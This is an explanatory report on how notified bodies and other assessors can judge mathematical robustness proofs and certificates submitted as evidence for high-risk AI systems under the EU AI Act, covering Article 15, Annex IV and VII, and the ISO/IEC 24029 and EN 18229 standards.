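# How conformity assessors can evaluate mathematical robustness claims submitted as compliance evidence

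## Robustness claims, proofs and the bodies that assess them

Conformity assessment is how a product's maker shows, before selling it, that it meets legal requirements. In the European Union it has long applied to toys, lifts, protective equipment and medical devices. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, extends it to "high-risk" AI systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The Act requires these systems to be robust, meaning roughly that they keep working properly when their inputs differ slightly from those expected.

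Providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market and submit the evidence, usually support robustness with test results. They can also offer a mathematical proof that a system's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. The statement being proved is called a robustness claim. Judging one takes some knowledge of how product approval works and what the mathematics covers.

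### Who assesses a product

A toy manufacturer, for example, analyses the risks, makes sure that the toy meets the legal requirements and puts the evidence into a technical file. Under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance for businesses, the manufacturer remains responsible for this even if a subcontractor designs or builds the toy. The easy route is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives a presumption of conformity, which means that the product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another technical solution has to explain more in the file.

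According to *Notified Bodies in the European Union*, Compliance Gate's guide for importers and manufacturers, a toy maker must use a notified body if no harmonised standard exists or if the maker has not applied the one that does. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before they are sold. No central EU office approves toys or other products that carry the CE mark.

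Riskier products get more outside scrutiny. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment, describes three risk categories for protective equipment. In the lowest category, only the manufacturer assesses the product. In the middle one, a notified body examines the design. In the highest, the notified body also monitors production, either by checking samples or by assessing the manufacturer's quality system.

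AI systems follow the same pattern, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Providers assess their own systems in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, without a notified body. The Act calls this internal control. A notified body assesses biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, goes through that law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that arrangement for medical devices but postponed the start of these duties for them until August 2028. Most medical devices that are or contain software need a notified body, as CEN-CENELEC point out.

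A third kind of assessor, the certification body, can audit an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and processes for developing and using AI, against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. As ISO (2023) describes it, the standard deals with how an organisation manages AI and does not go into the details of specific applications, so an organisation can pass the audit without anybody having looked closely at a particular classifier. The audit is easy to mistake for product approval because both are independent third-party assessments that end in a certificate.

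In this report, "assessor" means a notified body, a certification body's auditor, or the provider's own staff under internal control. Mathematicians also use the word "certificate", so the report distinguishes two kinds. An approval certificate is the document a notified body issues when it finds a system in conformity. A robustness certificate is a mathematical result about a single input, and a system can have thousands of them without having been approved for anything.

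### Scores, margins and small changes

A computer represents a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An image classifier turns that list into one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier's two highest scores for a photograph are 2.10 for "cat" and 1.85 for "dog", it picks "cat" with a margin of 0.25. It will keep picking "cat" as long as that margin stays positive.

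*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, states that for a great many trained networks, input changes too small to see on a display can change the network's answer.

This can happen in a classifier whose margin is just a weighted sum of the 30,000 numbers plus a constant. Suppose every weight has size 0.001 and half of them are negative. If each number changes by 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by 30,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.3. It goes from 0.25 to −0.05, and the classifier labels the cat a dog, although no single number has changed enough for anyone to notice.

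Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move this margin by less than 0.002. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that harmful changes take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large. A classifier can therefore do very well on noisy photographs and still be easy to fool on purpose.

Unlike a weighted sum, a real network passes the input through many layers, each of which can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Ten layers that can each double a difference can together multiply it by up to 1,024. The largest factor by which a network can multiply a difference is its Lipschitz constant, and early work on these failures found very large bounds on it for ordinary image classifiers.

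### Local robustness, radius and distance

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input alters its answer. Written out, with f for the classifier, x for the input and r for the size of change allowed:

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x)

The number r is called the radius, and the changed inputs x′ that the claim covers form the perturbation set. The claim must hold for every input in this set, so a single counterexample makes it false.

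The formula is incomplete without a measure of distance, and two are common. The L∞ distance is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The L2 distance, also called Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

- Largest single change: max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|
- Euclidean distance: √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

A limit of 0.01 on the largest single change allows every number in the photograph to change by up to 0.01. A Euclidean limit of 1 allows one number to go from 0 to 1 if the rest stay the same, or all 30,000 to change by about 0.006 each.

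For the simple cat-and-dog classifier, both radii can be worked out by hand. If no number moves by more than r, the margin falls by at most 30,000 × 0.001 × r, or 30r, so the answer stays the same as long as r is below 0.25 / 30, about 0.0083. The same reasoning gives a radius of about 1.44 in Euclidean distance. Both figures describe the same classifier at the same photograph, but someone who compared them without noticing the change of measure would think one result was 170 times better than the other.

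Local robustness, by definition, concerns only the surroundings of one input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that robustness around every possible input is much harder to prove, and that the methods for proving it cannot handle networks as large as the local methods can. The common practice is to prove local robustness at a sample of inputs and treat the result as an estimate for the rest. This is reasonable, but applying the result to the next patient or photograph is an ordinary statistical inference, however rigorous each proof was.

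The other limit is that the formula requires the classifier's answer to stay the same, not to be correct. If the photograph shows a fox, the classifier can provably give the same wrong label throughout the perturbation set. Some researchers use a version that looks nearly identical but requires every x′ to receive the input's correct label, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) does. Researchers usually address the problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a robustness certificate of at least a stated radius.

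### Tests, proofs and statistical certificates

Suppose a provider wants to show that its classifier is robust at a given photograph up to a radius of 0.0083, measured by the largest change to any single number in the image. In an ordinary image file, each number can then move up or down by at most two brightness levels, so it has up to five possible values. With about 30,000 numbers in the photograph, there are about 5 to the power of 30,000 possible images, a number with more than 20,000 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

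A test tries some of the possible changes to an input. A good test selects them with an attack, a search program that looks for the change most likely to flip the answer, rather than at random. If the attack succeeds, the claim is false. If it fails, the assessor has learned only that this attack found nothing with this much computing time. How reassuring that is depends on the attack, and the record isn't encouraging. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it holds against the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

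Assessors of software have met this problem before. CEN-CENELEC recount that, under the EU's earlier medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to have a full quality assurance system that a notified body would assess. Because nobody can test software exhaustively, the notified bodies looked at how the company built the product.

A proof covers all the images at once, including those that no attack would think to try. The calculation above, in which the margin falls by at most 30r, is a small example, because it never examines an individual changed image. For a deep network the reasoning is much harder. One approach starts from a known limit, L, on how far the network can stretch differences. If both inputs and scores use Euclidean distance, the margin divided by (√2 × L) is a safe radius. With a margin of 0.25 and L = 1, this gives about 0.18. With the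 factor of 1,024 from the ten doubling layers, it gives less than 0.0002, but the true safe distance might be far larger, because multiplying the layers' limits together usually overstates how far the whole network stretches differences. Another approach uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a robustness claim about the network. Exact answers can take impossibly long for large networks, so a verifier may also return "unknown".

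A small radius or an "unknown" is therefore weak evidence of fragility. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provability are separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a very simple classifier can have exact certificates that are too small to be useful.

A statistical certificate lies between a test and a proof. The usual method, randomized smoothing, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which the vote would not change. The radius comes from a theorem that requires the vote shares over all possible noise. The provider can only estimate these from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, say 99.9 per cent. Across 1,000 such certificates, an assessor should allow for about one that is wrong. Higher confidence requires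 more computing. The 0.1 per cent covers only bad luck in drawing the noise, not whether the test photographs resemble the ones that users will take.

If all three kinds of evidence concern the same perturbation set, a correct proof is the strongest and a failed attack the weakest. In practice, the sets often differ. A provider can test a classifier against fog, a scratched lens or a different make of camera, but those changes are hard to express as a distance and a radius. An assessor may therefore learn more from a modest test of the relevant changes than from a flawless proof that doesn't cover them.

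### The proved model and the deployed system

A robustness proof applies to the proved model, a mathematical function with fixed weights that takes in a list of numbers and returns a class. An assessor approves the deployed system, which is the product as it runs in use, including its sensors, preprocessing, software, hardware and updates. Most of the difficulty in using robustness proofs as compliance evidence comes from the differences between the proved model and the deployed system.

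Part of that distance comes from the system's purpose. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of the AI Act's robustness requirement, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which changes the system has to withstand and where people use it. A system that reads medical scans may have to cope with another model of scanner, a larger patient or a different dose of radiation. The Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues complain, gives no metrics or thresholds, so an assessor can't tell from it whether a radius of 0.0083 is enough or whether a radius is the right thing to ask for.

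The simple classifier shows what can go wrong even when the proof is correct. If somebody takes the same photograph under a brighter lamp and every number goes up by 0.05, the change is six times the proved radius, so the proof no longer applies. The classifier still gives the same answer, because half the weights are positive and half are negative and the changes cancel. If all the weights were negative instead, and the constant were adjusted to keep the original photograph's margin at 0.25, the proof and both radii would stay the same. But the brighter lamp would now lower the margin by 1.5, and this second classifier would label the cat a dog, even though its robustness certificate is identical to the first one's.

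## What a notified body may demand under the EU AI Act

An assessor could tell apart the two classifiers in the lamp example by testing both on a brighter photograph or by reading their weights. Whether the assessor may do either depends on the kind of product. For some high-risk systems, a notified body can run its own tests and, as a last resort, demand the trained model. For many others, nobody outside the company looks at the evidence before the system goes on sale.

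### What Article 15 requires

According to *Article 15*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The article sets no metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi and colleagues note, and prescribes no form of proof. An assessor therefore cannot reject a system merely because it lacks robustness certificates. A certificate does not establish compliance by itself either, however large its certified radius.

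*Recital 74*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, ties the appropriate level of robustness to the system's intended purpose. A robustness radius of 0.0083 might be ample for a camera in a sealed housing with its own lamp but irrelevant for a phone app.

Two paragraphs of Article 15 apply to changed inputs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, such as a dirty lens. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to manipulate the system, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. Although researchers call the subject robustness, a proof that a model withstands the worst change within a radius mostly supports paragraph 5, the cybersecurity paragraph, because that change rarely occurs by chance. The proof provides little evidence about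 problems like a dirty lens, and it doesn't address the other attacks in paragraph 5, such as tampering with the training data.

The distinction matters legally because, under a July 2026 EU amendment, some systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements. The provider of such a system may therefore meet the legal requirements on adversarial examples without submitting any robustness evidence under the AI Act.

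Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which might eventually give assessors a number to compare claims against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. For now, the provider proposes what counts as an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept it.

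### What the technical documentation must contain

The provider makes that case in its technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents, and these are the entries that matter most for a robustness proof:

- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
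- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this particular system
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the software versions and the intended hardware
- a detailed description of the provider's own solutions, if it has applied no harmonised standards

Annex IV doesn't mention proofs. A proof would fit most naturally under the validation procedures, where the verifier's output would count as a test log and the summary of results as a test report, which someone has to sign.

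The explanation of the metrics may be the most useful entry for an assessor who isn't a mathematician. Suppose a provider reports certified accuracy at a radius of 0.0083, measured by the largest change to any single input value, but doesn't explain why it chose that radius or that way of measuring distance. The assessor can object to this gap in the file without checking the proof.

The list requires the provider to describe the architecture, the general logic and the relevance of the different parameters, but not to supply the model's weights. A complete file can therefore lack the model that the theorem is about.

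Smaller companies may submit less detailed files. Article 11, as amended, lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Notified bodies must accept the form but can still ask for more evidence.

### Who examines the evidence

Article 43 determines whether an outside body reviews the file before the system goes on sale. The European Union amended part of it in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was adopted on 8 July 2026, published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Article 43* page has shown the old paragraph on regulated products with a notice that it is out of date, so assessors should use the version in the Official Journal.

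Biometric systems are the only group in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, that may need a notified body. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking), can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published by then was about quality management. Unless that changes, a biometric provider with a robustness proof will have to show it to an outside assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

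Everything else in Annex III goes through internal control, under Annex VI, so no outsider examines a proof before sale. The employees who ran the verifier may work alongside those who approve its results, or may be the same people. Jacobs and colleagues add that the provider assesses its quality management system only once under this procedure, with no equivalent of a notified body's later audits. National authorities can read the technical documentation afterwards, when people are already using the system. The Commission can move these systems to assessment by a notified body, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

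For medical devices, toys, lifts and other products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, the assessment under the product's own law must cover Article 15 and the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, as well as the provider's quality management system. Several points of Annex VII also apply, including those on data, tests and model access, which the final regulation kept after the Commission had proposed dropping them. Jacobs and colleagues, writing before the final text, warned that without these points notified bodies could, in some cases, assess the organisation without assessing the AI system at all.

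Some product laws, such as toy law, let a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of an assessment by a notified body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. There is no robustness standard yet, so manufacturers can't use this option. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment under medical device law, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the AI Act therefore doesn't classify the AI in them as high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it.

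The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where hardly any of the AI Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they should include robustness. But the provisions the Commission has to reflect don't include Article 43 or Annex VII, so a notified body for machinery can't assume it will have the same right to a trained model as a notified body for medical devices.

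The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, directly supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions that include all Annex I products. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The systems that need one will mostly be biometric. The Commission entrusts the assessment, which the provider pays for, to a notified body that acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job if it does the work badly.

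| System | Who assesses it before sale | Annex VII points that apply | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric, standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, at the provider's choice | All, if the provider chooses a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, standards missing or not fully applied | Notified body | All | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III systems | Provider | None | 2 December 2027 |
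| Products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body | 3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, part of 4.6, and 5 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | None directly | 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A medical device company could therefore sell an unchanged classifier to private clinics after August 2028 without ever showing that it meets Article 15.

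The rules for medical devices may also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI Act requirements, possibly including Article 15, because a product's own law already protects people at least as well. The EU is also reforming medical device law. The Commission published its proposal in December 2025, and it was still being debated in September 2026, when Trevino urged companies to look at the neglected parts (*Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). That same month, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members have a commercial interest in assessments, but the warning is worth taking seriously because much of what follows would then no longer apply to medical devices.

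### What Annex VII allows

Points 4.3 to 4.5 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* give a notified body access to progressively more of the provider's material. Under point 4.3, the body examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires it, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.

The testing data usually matter most for a robustness proof, because each local claim is about a particular input. If a provider certified robustness on 500 of the 5,000 photographs in its test set, the assessor can look at all 5,000 and see whether the 500 are a fair sample or just the sharp, well-lit ones.

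Assessors will probably use point 4.4 most. Under it, the notified body may require further evidence, such as the verifier's settings or the list of inputs for which it returned "unknown". It may also require the provider to run further tests, for example with the brighter lamp that the proof doesn't cover. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it "shall" carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. An assessor with serious doubts about the testing therefore shouldn't just note them.

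Point 4.5 entitles a notified body to access the training and trained models, including their "relevant parameters", if it needs that access to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and gives reasons for its request. This access is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

Under point 4.6, the body issues an approval certificate if the system conforms. The certificate gives the body's conclusions, any conditions and enough information to identify the system. If the system doesn't conform, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. When the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining changes the weights, so the provider will also need a new proof. Under point 4.7, the provider must tell the body about changes that could affect compliance, and the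 body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment.

A notified body for medical devices has the powers in points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5. Only the retraining paragraph of point 4.6 applies to it, and medical device law supplies the rules on issuing certificates. Point 4.7 doesn't apply, but Article 43 still requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Point 3, on the quality management system, and point 5 both apply. Point 5 provides for regular audits, extra tests and visits to the places where the provider develops and tests its systems.

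### Getting access to the weights

This order of steps suits tests better than proofs. A tester can learn a good deal about a system by running it and may never need to look inside. Annex VII puts access to the weights last, but someone checking a proof would normally want them at the start.

In the cat photograph example, the provider reports a radius of 0.0083 and hands over everything that Annex IV requires. The assessor reads that the margin is a weighted sum of 30,000 numbers plus a constant, runs the classifier on the photograph and gets the reported margin of 0.25. But if every weight actually has size 0.002 instead of 0.001, and the constant is adjusted to keep the margin on this photograph at 0.25, the margin can fall by 30,000 × 0.002 × r, or 60r. The true radius is then 0.25 / 60, or about 0.0042, which is half of what the provider reported. The assessor would see the same description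 and the same result on the photograph in both cases.

With a classifier this simple, the assessor could recover the weights without access to the model's internals by changing one input value at a time and recording how far the margin moves. This would take about 30,000 runs and an interface that shows the scores. A deep network is much harder to reconstruct, because the effect of changing one input value depends on all the others.

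Nobody can re-run a verifier's proof without the model's weights, because the weights are part of the statement it proves. Even if the verifier writes its reasoning to a file, a checker has to compare that file with the weights. Attacking the system through an interface can refute a robustness claim but cannot confirm it. Randomized smoothing certificates are easier to check because they use only the classifier's answers. A notified body can recompute them without access to the weights, provided that the interface accepts noisy copies of the input.

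A notified body probably cannot insist on the weights as "further evidence" under point 4.4. If it could, the conditions in point 4.5 would serve no purpose. It can ask the provider to disclose the weights voluntarily or make a reasoned request under point 4.5.

The body may struggle to show that access to the weights is "necessary". Article 15 doesn't require a proof, so the provider can reply that the body should test the system instead. If tests are enough to decide the case, the provider is right. The body then needs neither the weights nor the proof, and it shouldn't give the provider credit for a proof that nobody has checked. The request is much stronger if the provider relies on the proof to show resilience against adversarial examples and has done little testing of its own, because ordinary tests may then not be enough for the body to reach a conclusion.

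It is less clear how much the body has to try before asking for the weights. Read strictly, point 4.5 requires it to try the other means and find them insufficient. But the point covers only "reasonable" means, which probably excludes weeks of tests that couldn't confirm the claim even in principle. A good request would identify the claim, list what the body has already asked for and received, and explain why the remaining doubt can't be resolved without the weights. The requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no practice to go by yet.

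A refusal to hand over weights isn't in itself suspicious, because they may be among the most valuable things a company owns. One compromise is for the provider to re-run the proof on its own computers while the assessor watches and chooses the inputs. The assessor should also record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anybody alters a weight. Without the hash, nobody can check later whether the demonstration used the same weights as the product. A supervised re-run is weaker than an independent one, because the provider still controls the computers, but it's much better than accepting a signed report.

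A notified body can settle this most easily before the assessment begins, by telling the provider that it will count the proof only if it can re-run it. The provider can then decide whether the credit is worth the disclosure. Notified bodies have a commercial reason not to set this condition, because Annex VII lets the provider choose which body to apply to, and it can choose one that asks for less. The provider must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, but this only stops it from applying to two at once.

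## What the standards and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit cover

A notified body that counts a proof only if it can re-run it has a stronger position if it can cite a published standard. One international standard covers proofs about neural networks, and assessors can buy and use it today, but following it has no legal effect under the AI Act. The only standard that has legal effect under the Act covers quality management. The planned European standard on robustness has a number and a title, but no draft is on sale.

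### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness is a 2021 technical report that gives background on assessment methods. For *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 standards for a research project on AI in drones and vehicles, and chose only Parts 1 and 2 of this series for close study. They mark Part 1 as optional for the AI Act. An assessor can use it for orientation, but it has no requirements to check a provider's proof against.

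Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware meets a specification. The developer describes the system as a mathematical model, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and then runs a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. If a provider's file contains only proofs, the assessor should ask how many runs produced a counterexample or no conclusion.

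The requirement must refer to a domain, the set of possible inputs, described by measurable attributes. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels. The attributes don't have to be limits on individual pixels. One of ISO/IEC's examples is the claim that a network still recognises a car after any rotation of the image within 5 degrees.

In the lamp example, a different choice of attribute would have distinguished the two classifiers. Both have the same proved radius of 0.0083 for changes to individual numbers. Suppose the provider instead chooses overall brightness as the attribute and lets all 30,000 numbers rise or fall together by up to 0.05. In the first classifier, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the margin stays at 0.25 and a formal method can prove the claim. In the second, all the weights are negative, so a rise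 of s lowers the margin to 0.25 − 30s. The margin reaches zero when s is about 0.0083, so a formal method can find a counterexample. Part 2 accommodates both domains, so a provider that has proved only the claim about individual numbers could also have tested the brightness claim under the standard.

Part 2 defines four properties that a developer can examine:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. The robustness claims in this report are stability claims.
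- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. For the cat photograph, changing every number by up to 0.005 can lower the margin by at most 0.15.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. It could reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of the photograph.
- Reachability describes whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment, such as a robot arm entering a space where people work. It has little bearing on a classifier that only labels images.

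A developer can ask a closed question about stability, such as whether a classifier's answer stays "cat" for every input change up to 0.005, or an open one, such as how large the changes can get before the answer stops being "cat". ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for any decision-making network, provided that the correct output is already known. The condition is needed because a stable answer can still be wrong, as when a classifier consistently labels a fox as a cat.

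In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). Under Part 2, a stability criterion "shall" define the inputs it covers, the possible outputs and the expected property. Part 2 only recommends that the training data be representative of the data the network will meet in use.

The binding part is easy to satisfy. For the cat photograph, the inputs are all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.008, the outputs are "cat" and "dog", and the property is that the answer stays "cat". A provider could make the limit a thousand times smaller and still define the criterion just as completely.

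Two other rules are more useful to an assessor. The criterion has to hold throughout the stated domain, not just for a set of examples, so a provider with robustness certificates for 500 photographs can't call them a stability result for "photographs of cats and dogs". Part 2 also allows comparisons between networks only if they perform the same task and the criterion is used to prove the same objective over the same domain. A provider therefore can't use Part 2 to claim that its radius, measured in Euclidean distance, is better than a competitor's radius, measured by the largest single change.

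### Choosing a method, and what Part 2 leaves open

The choice of method depends partly on the network's architecture and the type of input, both of which Part 2 covers. Part 2 describes several families of methods, including solvers, abstract interpretation and model checking. A solver turns the network and the claim into mathematical constraints and searches for an input that breaks the claim. Abstract interpretation passes a simplified description of a whole set of inputs through the network at once.

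The simplification saves time but can lose information. If a network computes x − x for an x between 0 and 1, the result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term calculates a range of −1 to 1. The method may then fail to prove a true claim. A provider that got many inconclusive results from a fast method could try a more exact one on those inputs, and an assessor can reasonably ask whether it did. ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can have trouble with large networks, though they consider these methods applicable to every type of network.

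Part 2 also covers the network's life cycle, from design and validation to deployment and monitoring, where it addresses changes in robustness. A single verifier run before release covers only a small part of this life cycle.

The standard doesn't specify how large the stable domain has to be. Its definition of a stability criterion includes no minimum radius and no minimum share of test inputs for which the developer must obtain a proof. The provider has to supply and justify both numbers.

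ISO/IEC wrote Part 2 for AI developers. It has no clause on what a notified body should re-run, how many proofs to sample or when to reject one. An assessor can turn its requirements into questions for the provider, but has to decide what to do with the answers without guidance from the standard.

The assessment covers the neural network, which is only one component of the deployed system. ISO/IEC recognise that the surroundings also matter. In their example of a medical scanner, two images of the same patient differ because the patient has moved, the light has changed or a later processing step has added noise. The developer then verifies the network against a mathematical stand-in for the real change, such as raising every pixel value by the same amount to represent a brighter lamp. A proof about the network can't show whether a real lamp changes the image in that way.

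Part 3, on statistical methods, is closer in subject to randomized smoothing than Part 2 is, but it is still a draft as far as the public record shows. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, dates the draft to February 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reported that voting would stay open until 27 April. A provider that relies on Part 3 should give the draft's date, because the committee can still change the text.

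### The European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that write the European standards for the Act, missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first standard they published was EN 18286, on quality management. Its draft failed a vote of the national members that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirmed its publication in July.

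The Commission has since cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard applies from, under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers that follow it now get a presumption of conformity, but only with the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act. Product robustness falls under Article 15, so the assessor has to examine a proof as closely as before.

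The robustness standard will belong to the EN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework" (drafts are marked "pr", as in prEN 18229). In February 2026 the series had two parts, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. The working group had finished its version and was about to send it to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on robustness.

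Robustness reappeared in August as a separate Part 5. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on it and lists no draft. DIN gives the same start date for Part 4, on accuracy. The committee can presumably work from the robustness text it had in February, but it has given no public date for finishing.

The renumbering could mislead an assessor. DIN's entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but the description below the title is of a standard on transparency. A provider that cites "prEN 18229-2" in support of a proof might have followed the old robustness draft or copied the number from a list without opening the document. The assessor should ask for the title and date as well as the number.

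Even when finished, Part 5 may not set a minimum radius. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can specify methods and evidence but can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation, for example, would be unacceptable in software that supports medical diagnosis. They want separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds. The old Part 2 seemed to take the same approach, since DIN described it as high-level requirements with a method for adapting them to particular applications. If Part 5 keeps that design, a medical device company could follow it and still have to justify its choice of radius.

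The first edition could also be rough. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that delayed drafts that pass their public enquiry can skip the final vote, with the committee addressing comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If Part 5 takes that route, assessors should expect a second edition fairly soon and record which edition a provider used.

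Two other drafts matter for proofs. The first, prEN 18285, is a framework for conformity assessment and the only one of these European drafts that addresses the assessor's own work. *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article by VDE, a German technical association that also sells consulting on the subject, predicts that the standard will list the types of evidence required for each part of the Act, give notified bodies guidance on how deeply to audit and how to sample, and include report templates. VDE's outline of the standard doesn't mention mathematical proofs, so it isn't clear whether the final version will treat a verifier's output differently from a test report.

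The second, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity. Because Article 15 puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, a proof of robustness to the worst input change within a radius may fall under this standard instead of the one with "robustness" in its title.

| Standard | Latest known status | What it offers someone judging a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | Background on methods |
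| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Rules for stating and proving a claim, without thresholds |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, February 2026 | Statistical methods |
| EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Requirements for the provider's quality management |
| prEN 18229-5 | Work began August 2026 | Robustness requirements, once written |
| prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 | Cybersecurity requirements |
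| prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | A procedure for the assessment itself |

### Assessing a proof without a presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Without that presumption, the provider has to prove conformity. Bisconti and Galisai write that each provider then submits evidence in a different form, which makes cases hard to compare.

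A sensible assessor starts with Article 15 and the product's intended purpose, and lists the changes the system will meet in use before reading the proof. An assessor who reads the proof first can easily end up checking only the changes the provider chose to cover. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 then supplies most of the questions: which domain, outputs, property and method were used, and how many runs were inconclusive.

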